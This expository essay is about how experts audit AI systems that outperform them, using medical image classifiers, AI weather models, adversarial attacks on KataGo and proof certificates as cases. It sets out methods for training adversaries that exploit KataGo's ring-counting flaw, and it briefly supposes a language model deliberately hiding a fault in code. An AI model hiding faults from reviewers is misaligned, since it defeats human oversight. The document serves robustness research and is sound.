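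To interpret other findings, the panel needed to know how the images had been collected. For example, a pale ring around the cornea lowered the predicted chance of poorly controlled blood sugar. This was surprising because the ring is more common in older people, and blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel noted that the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were probably healthier than average. If that explanation is right, the classifier had learned a pattern from the programme that might not hold for patients outside it.

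The panel could not describe some features clearly or explain them, even though StylEx's animations made the changes visible. An auditor in this position knows that the classifier uses something but cannot judge whether it should use it.

Race is the hardest case. Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which DeGrave says no physician is known to have done. Investigators tested possible indirect explanations and found no clear basis for the networks' success. Lang and colleagues trained a similar network on chest X-rays from Boston to distinguish Black patients from others. When it scored a Black patient and another patient, both chosen at random, it gave the Black patient the higher score 96.1% of the time.

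Their panel examined three features. More conspicuous bones raised the predicted chance that a patient was Black, while larger upper lungs and a higher collarbone lowered it. The panel thought that conspicuous bones might reflect denser bone, but would not attribute the difference to biology, because diet, environment and other unmeasured factors also affect bone. It thought the other two features were probably indirect effects of medical care or of how the data were collected.

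A panel can easily explain a result after the fact, as the panel did with the collarbone. The collarbone sits higher in X-rays taken at the bedside, when the patient is lying down. Black patients are in hospital more often, so the panel expected a high collarbone to raise the predicted chance that the patient was Black, but it lowered it. The panel then suggested that bedside X-rays in this collection came disproportionately from White patients. That may be true, but the same idea could have explained either result. Testing the network separately on bedside and standing X-rays would be more informative. StylEx also ranks features by how often they change the output, so the ranking does not show how much of the network's accuracy they account for.

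If a network trained to detect disease also learned to recognize race and used it, a radiologist auditing the network could not tell by looking at the X-rays.

### What the pictures can leave out

A generator may be unable to draw the feature that a classifier uses. DeGrave and colleagues used a type of generator that handles large changes of shape poorly, so it might not show that the size of a mole matters. It also reveals little about features that are rare in the photographs, such as stitches, or that matter only in combination. Screening further limits what the audit can show, since only 92 images from a collection of 889 clinical photographs entered the final analysis.

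*TACE* (2024), which proposes a rival method, reports that the StylEx generator often changes the shape of the organ and produces anatomy that matches no real condition. Newer generators produce more realistic pictures. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated pictures of the retina from real ones, though a realistic picture can still omit the feature that matters.

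These audits can also miss features that the auditors cannot see. Neural networks can respond to changes in an image that are invisible to people, and DeGrave suggests that some of the unexplained abilities of medical networks may depend on such patterns. DeGrave and colleagues tuned their generators to make visible changes, then recorded only what two people noticed and could describe. A shortcut found this way and confirmed by a direct test like the colour shift is almost certainly real, but a classifier may still have a shortcut even if the audit finds none.

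### Physical tests of weather models

Meteorologists can audit a system that forecasts better than they do because they know how the atmosphere responds to certain disturbances. They can introduce one of these disturbances into the model's atmosphere and check whether the response follows known physics.

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which was about as accurate as the best physics-based models of the time. They began with an average atmosphere $\bar{x}$ for the season. Let $N$ be one step of the AI model. Left alone, the model would turn the average into ordinary weather, so they subtracted that change at every step:

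$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \big[N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\big] + f$$

If $x_t = \bar{x}$ and the added disturbance $f$ is zero, nothing ever changes. Whatever happens after a disturbance is therefore the model's response to it. They ran four experiments:

- **Tropical heating.** A weak, steady source of heat produced the nearby winds that theory predicts, and waves spread from it towards both poles over twenty days.
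- **Winter storms.** A region of low pressure high above the western North Pacific grew into a realistic train of storms. The same disturbance in summer produced much weaker ones.
- **Wind and pressure.** They lowered the pressure in one place and left the air still. The wind first blew towards the low, reaching about 5 metres per second after an hour. As the Earth's rotation requires, it then turned until it blew almost along the lines of equal pressure after six hours.
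- **Hurricanes.** Areas of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they began at least about 5 hectopascals below their surroundings. When the researchers removed all water vapour from the air, a disturbance that had grown rapidly died out instead.

In all four experiments, the effects of a local disturbance spread outwards much as they do in the real atmosphere. Hakim and Masanam had expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the model's training prevents this. The smooth average atmosphere was also unlike anything in the training data, so the model is less likely to have relied on memorised weather patterns. However, the researchers chose the tests themselves, judged the results mostly by their general shape, and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model.

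*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (November 2026) tested four models by giving each one perfect information about one quantity, such as temperature, partway through a 60-day forecast. Temperature, wind and pressure constrain one another in the real atmosphere, so a physically consistent model should then predict the other quantities better too. The models responded very differently. The two general-purpose models, Aurora and Prithvi WxC, adjusted the other quantities sensibly, even in the tropics.

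Meteorologists had assumed for decades that this kind of correction mostly fails in the tropics, so an auditor who relied on that view would have rated the better models lower. The researchers take the result to confirm a 1969 prediction that had fallen out of favour. Their reasoning is partly circular, because they use the models as evidence about the atmosphere while testing whether the models represent it correctly.

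Expert tests can also trace a fault to its source. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, a Google DeepMind model, predicted storms' positions better than Europe's leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. FGN also reproduced the link between stronger winds and lower pressure, although its training scored the two separately. But it underestimated the strongest winds. The likely cause is that FGN first trained on a reconstruction of past weather that understates cyclones' peak winds. Later training on better data did not remove the error.

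### Storms withheld from training

Physical tests do not show how a model will handle an event more extreme than any in its training data. To find out, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained separate versions of the FourCastNet model on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, while others lacked every tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes, either worldwide or in one ocean region. They then tested the version trained without any of these storms worldwide on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

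All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather overall, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them. But the model could not forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data, according to envfluids, the research group that ran the study. The model did better when strong storms were missing from only one region, because it could apply some of what it had learned from storms elsewhere.

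This is better evidence than a list of failed forecasts, because the ability disappeared when the researchers changed the training data. It also takes more computation, since each version needs its own training run. FourCastNet is no longer among the best models, and Chalumeau and colleagues' results show that newer ones forecast rare storms well. Those results do not contradict this finding, because the 2025 storms were not necessarily stronger than those in the training data.

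Good average performance can also hide less extreme gaps. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) describes Pangu-Weather as comparable overall to the leading physics-based model, but finds it worse at predicting typhoons that turn suddenly. An auditor needs some knowledge of typhoons to think of testing these storms separately.

Comparing several models can reveal a problem even when nobody knows the right answer. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' simulations of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024. The models reproduced the historical climate as well as a conventional model did, although some underestimated the warming. When they were tested outside the range of their training, their predictions diverged. Those predictions cannot all be right, so reproducing the past climate well is not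 enough reason to trust any one of the models outside that range.

### When unphysical behavior improves the forecast

Meteorologists may also find plainly unphysical behavior that still helps the forecast. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very quickly and eventually affect large weather systems (the butterfly effect). Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, confirm that accurate AI weather models lack this effect. They also trained models to run backwards and work out earlier weather from later weather. These gave useful results for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forecast model. Such backward prediction should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information about the past, and small errors should grow rapidly when a model runs these processes in reverse.

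They attribute both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The models learn how those motions affect large weather systems on average, without the rapid growth of errors that comes with simulating them. Pangu-Weather has versions with different time steps, which makes it possible to test this explanation. The version with 24-hour steps lacks the butterfly effect and gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps, run continuously, comes much closer to showing the effect but gives useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

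Pangu-Weather did well in all four of Hakim and Masanam's experiments but lacks a butterfly effect, so a model can pass one reasonable set of physical tests and fail another. An auditor who required a butterfly effect might make the forecasts worse. Its absence may be harmless to someone who wants to know where a hurricane will be in five days, but it would be a serious fault for a scientist using the model to study how far ahead anyone can predict the weather.

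## Relying on tested performance, and the flaw found in superhuman Go programs

The weather models are accurate even though they lack a butterfly effect, which is a reason to judge systems by their results alone. On this view, experts should check a system's answers in enough cases of the right kind and not ask for its reasoning.

The philosopher Alex John London argued for relying on tested performance in 2019 by comparing medical AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They were right to use both drugs because patients who took them did better. London saw no good reason to require a fuller explanation of how a diagnostic network works than of how a drug works.

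A convincing theory can also mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors reasoned that suppressing them with drugs would save lives. In a large trial in the late 1980s, patients given one of two such drugs died more than twice as often as those given a placebo.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, who study AI in medicine, argued in 2021 that current explanations of AI decisions falsely reassure doctors. A heat map highlights an area of an image but doesn't show what in that area mattered, and doctors tend to assume that the network used the same signs they would. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended testing systems thoroughly on varied groups of patients instead, though they accepted that developers can use explanations to look for faults.

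The comparison with drugs is imperfect because the results of a drug trial stay useful for longer than the results of a test on a network. A tablet of aspirin is the same in every hospital, and human bodies change little from one decade to the next. But a network's inputs may change whenever a clinic buys a new camera, and its developers may replace the network within a year.

### What a clean test result establishes

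Suppose a system makes no mistakes in $n$ independent test cases. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes every test case, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about three divided by the number of cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%. A single failure in those cases would raise it to about 0.16%. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million cases without a failure.

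The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent, so two photographs of the same patient provide less evidence than photographs of two patients. It also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. If 1% of patients have a rare condition, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 patients with it. If the system makes no errors on the sample, that limits the failure rate among patients with the condition only to about 10%, and it sets no limit for patients at a hospital that the sample left out.

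Testers usually measure how often a game-playing program beats its opponents, but a win rate doesn't show how far the program is from perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes a check of two leading programs for awari, an African board game, against a database of perfect play. The programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, although people had assumed they were almost perfect.

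### Training a program to beat KataGo

KataGo easily passes ordinary performance tests. Its strength depends on how many visits, or passes down the tree of continuations, its search makes before each move. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that their version of KataGo was much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. They then trained an adversarial policy against it, a player trained to make one particular opponent blunder rather than to play well in general.

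Wang and colleagues changed the usual training by self-play in three ways:

1. The adversary began with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from the positions in which it was its own turn, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. In its search, the adversary used its own network to choose its own moves and KataGo's policy network to predict the replies. A program that learns by playing itself assumes that its opponent plays as it does.
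3. The opponent became harder in stages. The adversary first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and then the latest version with more and more search.

The researchers had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but the method made no use of its weights.

The first adversary the researchers trained exploited a scoring rule used in computer Go. A game ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules leave every stone on the board unless a player has captured it. The adversary secured one corner and scattered hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had won. The adversary then passed too and won on the count, because the territory around its stray stones did not count for KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games this way. When the researchers stopped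 KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This adversary won by capturing stones. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo made ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

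This adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The researchers also let the public play it on a Go server, where it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games. Novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so ratings on a single scale of strength cannot represent all three results.

### The cyclic flaw

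In Go, stones of one colour that are adjacent along the board's lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling all of them. The adversary starts by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that connect into a ring. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game.

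KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of such a game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team studied one game in which KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189, and thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found the right move.

In *Ars Technica article about go*, the forum user luigi quotes an explanation by David Wu, KataGo's creator. Wu thinks the network learned to judge whether a group is safe by something like starting anywhere on the group, walking along it in every direction, and counting liberties until the group ends. On a ring-shaped group the walk never ends, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the group as much safer than it is. Wu estimates that this rule gives the right answer for more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training puts little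 pressure on the network to learn a better one. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post, Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right.

Wang and colleagues found support for it in a position from a real game, where swapping the colour of one stone breaks the ring. The best moves stay the same and the score changes by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently. Inside the network, the two positions produced similar activity up to the 25th layer and then very different activity in two or three parts of the 26th. The researchers add that the mistake may begin earlier.

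More search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes but not all of them. Of ten positions where KataGo had played a losing move after 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. The researchers also took five positions from games that the adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits. In all five, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

People can use the flaw without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, the strongest program on a public Go server. Pelrine also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo.

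Other programs share the flaw. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A player that weak would normally win none. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, according to the game records in *Human games*. Other people have since used the method to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

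### Three attempts at a repair

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, and about 0.08% of its self-play games started from one. By May 2023 this seemed to have worked. The original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits, so by the rule of three its chance of winning a game was below about 0.75%. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of 400 games even though KataGo now had 4,096 visits. The first test had correctly measured KataGo's risk against the old adversary, but it did not show how KataGo would do against a new one.

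In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested later versions of Wu's repair and two other repairs by training new adversaries against each defended program.

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year and never lost to the original adversary. New adversaries still beat it, either with another ring attack or with a new method called the "gift attack". In the gift attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stopped it from recapturing. The gift attack adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits per move, but did much worse when KataGo searched more. Wu added both kinds of position to the training, and by May 2024 KataGo lost only 3% of games to the ring attack that had beaten it most often. Another adversary, which built larger and longer rings,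 beat the May version.

To make KataGo more resistant to attack, the researchers trained it against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were against itself. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but not the one trained in the last round. Becoming more resistant also made it somewhat weaker at ordinary play, and the original KataGo won 66% of games against it.

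Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods and combine the results. Wu and others suspected that this made rings of stones hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. It reached about the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals, but it had the same flaw. A commentator who had also blamed convolutions conceded the point in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research.

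| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by the new ring adversary | Adversary's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer itself had little training. Attacks on the defended versions of KataGo took little compute compared with training KataGo, though they generally took more work than attacking an undefended version.

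Because convolutions are not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect learning by self-play. A program whose only opponent makes the same mistakes gains little from building rings or attacking them. The programs also failed to apply what they learned about one ring to others. The new attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it, which a human player would see as minor variations on one idea.

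### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has become stronger since these tests, but there is little evidence on whether it still has the flaw. Its release notes for 2025 and May 2026 (the latest is KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026) list no new defence against rings. This is weak evidence that the flaw remains, because Wu made the earlier repairs through training data, not the software. A feature from October 2025 helps with blind spots in general, but the user has to find the blind spot first. If the user steps through a line of play until KataGo finds a move it had missed, KataGo can keep that discovery when the user steps back to an earlier position.

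The May 2026 notes also announce experimental support for training transformers, and KataGo has since released a transformer network. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in *Transformers are here* that analysis is significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by another research group, found that a network mixing transformer and convolutional layers resisted the original adversary better than a purely convolutional one. Neither result settles whether transformers fix the flaw, because KataGo's earlier repairs also worked against the original adversary. A better test would be to train a new adversary against the new network, but nobody appears to have published one.

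Shin's match in July 2026 provides no evidence on this either, because Shin won by conventional means. Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and set out to protect that lead. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that in the second game Shin chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won that game by 4.5 points and the deciding game by 11.5, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026).

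### Whether an explanation would have found the flaw

Experts had partly noticed the weakness, though years of study had not taught professionals to beat KataGo this way. In the post that luigi quotes, Wu recalls testing other Go networks a couple of years earlier and finding that they had great trouble with rings. One of Wang's colleagues had also built a position by hand that misled KataGo, which gave the team the idea for the project. The team describes a hand-made position in which Black can win with a very simple strategy, but KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40% of the time as Black.

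People who knew Go well could therefore find positions that KataGo misjudged, but they had not found a way to reach such positions in a real game against an opponent that otherwise plays superbly. The automated search found a way, and human experts could then learn the method from its games.

A full explanation of the network might have revealed the flaw sooner. Anyone who knew that KataGo counted liberties by walking along a group could have worked out on paper what would happen on a ring, and so passed Filan's test of predicting how the program responds to a new strategy. But nobody has extracted such a rule from the network, and Wu inferred it from the program's mistakes. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* expresses the hope that researchers could find the rule inside KataGo, but presumes that the network is much too large for existing methods. Wang and colleagues compared the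 network's internal activity in different positions, but they had to know already which positions to compare.

A partial explanation of KataGo's play would probably not have helped experts find the flaw. "This group is safe because it has many liberties" is a good reason in almost every game, so professionals would have accepted it. An expert who had learned a hundred such reasons could have predicted many of KataGo's moves and still had no reason to suspect the way it counts liberties.

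Supporters of testing can therefore cite the discovery as evidence for their view. The search was itself a test of performance, which needed only the results of games and the ability to run KataGo. Ordinary testing samples typical games, while Wang and colleagues searched for the games that KataGo was most likely to lose. If ring fights decided one ordinary game in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 games would have only a 26% chance of including such a game.

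But this kind of search gives no guarantee like the rule of three. If it finds nothing, the system may be sound or the search may have been too weak. Tseng and colleagues used several adversaries to attack a version of KataGo that had gone through nine rounds of training. At 4,096 visits, one won 4% of its games and another won 59%. Testers who had tried only the first would have thought the training had almost fixed the flaw.

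It also takes a very large number of attempts, each scored automatically. Go is ideal because a computer can play the games and count the result. For a retinal classifier, a program can easily search for altered photographs that change the answer, but somebody still has to decide whether the new answer is wrong. A hurricane model's forecast can be checked only against the weather that actually occurs.

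Domain experts can still help with such a search, because they can recognise a blunder by a program that would normally beat them. Tseng and colleagues use this ability in a standard they call human robustness. A system fails the standard if an observer who knows it is about to fail could ask an ordinarily skilled person to take over for a few decisions, and that person would consistently and intentionally do much better without being told what will happen next. All three defended programs failed, since even an amateur could have avoided the decisive mistakes. Experts can apply this standard only to failures they can recognise. For example, an ophthalmologist who cannot tell a man's retina from a woman's could not take over from the retinal classifier.

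### How much a rare flaw matters

The passing trick hardly matters in normal use. It depended on a rule that people don't normally play by, it worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a simple change stopped it. The ring attack is more serious because it wins by an ordinary capture under any rules.

Ring fights are nevertheless rare. In the comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu says that a notable one comes up in top professional play only every few years and usually makes news. A professional who uses KataGo to prepare openings loses almost nothing by ignoring the flaw. The same reasoning can apply in medicine. If a screening network misjudges one patient in 10,000 and the doctors it assists would misjudge ten, a hospital should not reject the network because its one error looks absurd.

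This reply is sound as long as nobody is choosing the cases. After Wang and colleagues published their games, anyone who wanted to beat KataGo could deliberately steer play into the rare position. A fraud-detection system faces a similar risk, because fraudsters look for whatever it misses. The retinal network is safer in this respect because patients aren't trying to fool it. But rare cases can also become common without an opponent, for example if a hospital starts to admit a different group of patients.

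A strong record also discourages people from looking for flaws. According to 羊城晚报, a human player who sees an AI program leave an unsettled group undefended will almost always assume that it has a reply ready, so top players try to avoid fights. That assumption is usually right, but it may have helped hide the flaw for years, because few players would think of attacking a large ring that KataGo had left undefended.

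## Systems whose answers or workings can be checked directly

Experts can avoid relying on a system's track record by using only systems whose workings they can read, or by accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof they can check.

### Models that are readable from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that designers should make a model intelligible from the start instead of explaining it afterwards, much as Michie wanted programs to fit within the human window. She asks this of models used for decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to release a prisoner or how to treat a patient. In her view, a readable model provides its own explanation, while a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, people could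 use the explanation and discard the model.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin and colleagues wrote a program that searches for short lists of rules, and ran it on data from Broward County, Florida. The list it found predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

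- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences;
- of any age, with more than three earlier offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS. To find such a list, the program minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training cases misclassified}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

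This comparison is weak evidence about superhuman systems, because COMPAS is not one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Her work on New York's electricity grid is more relevant. The algorithms she tried for predicting failures differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Her team found errors in the data by reading the simpler models, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. In a 2018 competition to predict credit defaults, the organisers asked for opaque models with explanations attached, but a readable model did just as well.

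Rudin has a theoretical reason to expect this. For many datasets, a large number of different models have nearly the same accuracy. If there are enough of these models, at least one is probably simple. Random noise in the outcomes makes this more likely, because a complicated model gains little accuracy by fitting detail that will not recur in new cases. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* draws the strong conclusion that there is often "no excuse" for continuing to use black boxes.

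In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits the argument to noisy problems. For example, whether a person is arrested again depends on chance and on much that no form records. Image recognition has little of this noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that extremely complex networks dominate both image recognition and language.

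Go and chess are also free of noise, because the rules fix the result of perfect play from any position. Rudin's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a simple program to match KataGo, and experience with chess suggests that one would not. Stockfish's developers added a neural network to their hand-written evaluation in 2020 because the program played better with it, and removed the hand-written part in 2023. As of December 2026, no readable program is known to play either game as well as the best networks. Using a readable formula may also reduce accuracy in predicting sex from retinal photographs. Yamashita and colleagues' formula was less accurate than Korot and colleagues' network, though the two were tested on different photographs.

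For images, Rudin proposes partly readable networks. One identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. People can check which comparisons produced the answer, but ordinary opaque layers still compute the similarities.

Rudin also suggests that regulators bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. Both rules would still allow a superhuman network that no readable model matches in accuracy. Under the milder rule, experts would at least learn how much accuracy they would lose by insisting on a readable model.

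### Readable programs written by language models

People may have failed to write a readable program as strong as KataGo only because it takes too much work. *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a post on an online forum, proposes giving the work to a language model. Experts would read the program the model wrote and use that program for the task, so nobody would need to understand the model itself. For example, experts might be able to prove that a medical program never recommends homeopathy, whatever the patient types.

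Caspar Oesterheld, an AI researcher, suggested a variant in a comment on the post. Given a strong network, the language model should write a new program that performs about as well and explain it. This is no harder than explaining the original network, since a full explanation of the original would also complete the task. It may be easier, because the language model can choose a design that is simple to explain. For chess, Oesterheld imagined a language model writing a thousand small functions that each detect one feature of a position, such as three pawns in front of the king. A neural network would still weigh the features, but it could be smaller and leave less to explain.

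Oesterheld also raised the main objection, that a strong program may have to value a feature only because it works on average. The commenter interstice had made the same objection about KataGo. Oesterheld therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully explain the strongest chess networks. The post's author replied that people give each other advice that works on average all the time, for example that it often helps to solve a maze from the end. The author added that a rule is acceptable if people can understand what it tells them to do.

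This reply is convincing for one rule but less so for thousands of weighted rules, as Quinlan's unreadable decision tree showed. Even so, readable rules might have exposed KataGo's flaw, because a programmer could have seen in the code how it counts liberties. Another commenter doubted that such programs would be robust, because interesting tasks have many exceptions and many special rules can interact in unexpected ways. The language model might also deliberately hide a fault in the code, so reviewers would need to be able to find it.

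The best-known experiment of this kind is Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023. A language model repeatedly rewrote a short program, and an automatic scorer kept the best versions. One task was to pack items into as few boxes as possible, placing each item as it arrived. FunSearch found a rule that used fewer boxes than the standard rules, and the researchers could see that it worked by avoiding small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. This is encouraging, but a packing rule is far simpler than a Go program, and nobody appears to have published a similar attempt to match KataGo.

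### How a program checks that no solution exists

If an answer comes with a certificate that people can check, they can accept the answer without reading the program that produced it. A solution to a puzzle is often its own certificate, because anyone can check that it fits the rules, but a claim that a puzzle has no solution needs a separate certificate.

Programs called SAT solvers handle many such claims. A solver takes a list of constraints on yes-or-no choices and either finds choices that satisfy them all or reports that there are none. Solvers are complicated and have had bugs, so users have them write a proof as they work. A much simpler program then checks the proof.

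Suppose someone wants to colour each of the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are never all the same colour when $a + b = c$. The numbers $a$ and $b$ may be equal.

1. The user turns the puzzle into constraints. There are six sums: 1+1=2, 1+2=3, 1+3=4, 2+2=4, 1+4=5 and 2+3=5. Each gives two constraints, that its numbers are not all red and not all blue.
2. The solver searches for a colouring and writes down each new constraint it derives. Here it needs only "1 is not red", followed by a last line stating that no colouring exists.
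3. The checker assumes the opposite of the first line, that 1 is red, and follows the constraints that leave only one option. They make 2 blue, then 4 red, then 3 and 5 blue. But 2+3=5, and these three numbers are now all blue, which breaks a constraint. The checker accepts the line and adds it to the list.
4. The checker tests the last line in the same way. Now 1 must be blue, which makes 2 red, 4 blue, and 3 and 5 red. This breaks the constraint that 2, 3 and 5 are not all red, so no colouring exists.

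The checker never guesses, and it rejects the proof if any line fails to produce a contradiction in this way, so it can be short enough for people to examine closely. Checkers for harder problems have one more rule, which lets a solver ignore solutions that differ only by a symmetry, such as swapping the two colours.

In 2017 the computer scientist Marijn Heule used this method to settle the same puzzle for five colours. The numbers from 1 to 160 can be coloured, but those from 1 to 161 cannot. Anyone can confirm the first claim by taking a list of 160 colours and checking 6,400 sums. The second claim rules out more than $10^{112}$ colourings, and its proof takes up two petabytes (two million gigabytes). Heule checked the proof with a program that had itself been formally proved correct. The proof is too long for anyone to read, and it does not show any general reason why the limit is 160.

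### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians can also write more ordinary proofs in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check them. In Lean, a small program called the kernel has to accept every proof, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, so the case is evidence about certificates but not about single-task systems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that no readable paper came with the proof because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

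One day later, Lean's community certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
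4. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. They worked on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

The first ground is especially strong because people wrote the statement well before the proof existed (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

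None of this required anyone to follow the argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks that found no errors and offers a guide for readers, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide's 22 November draft is 265 pages long but still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Three days later, a version of the proof with only 76,000 lines appeared, and it also passed Rubinstein's checks. Someone still has to find the ideas in the proof, but this should be easier in the new version, which is more than 200 times shorter.

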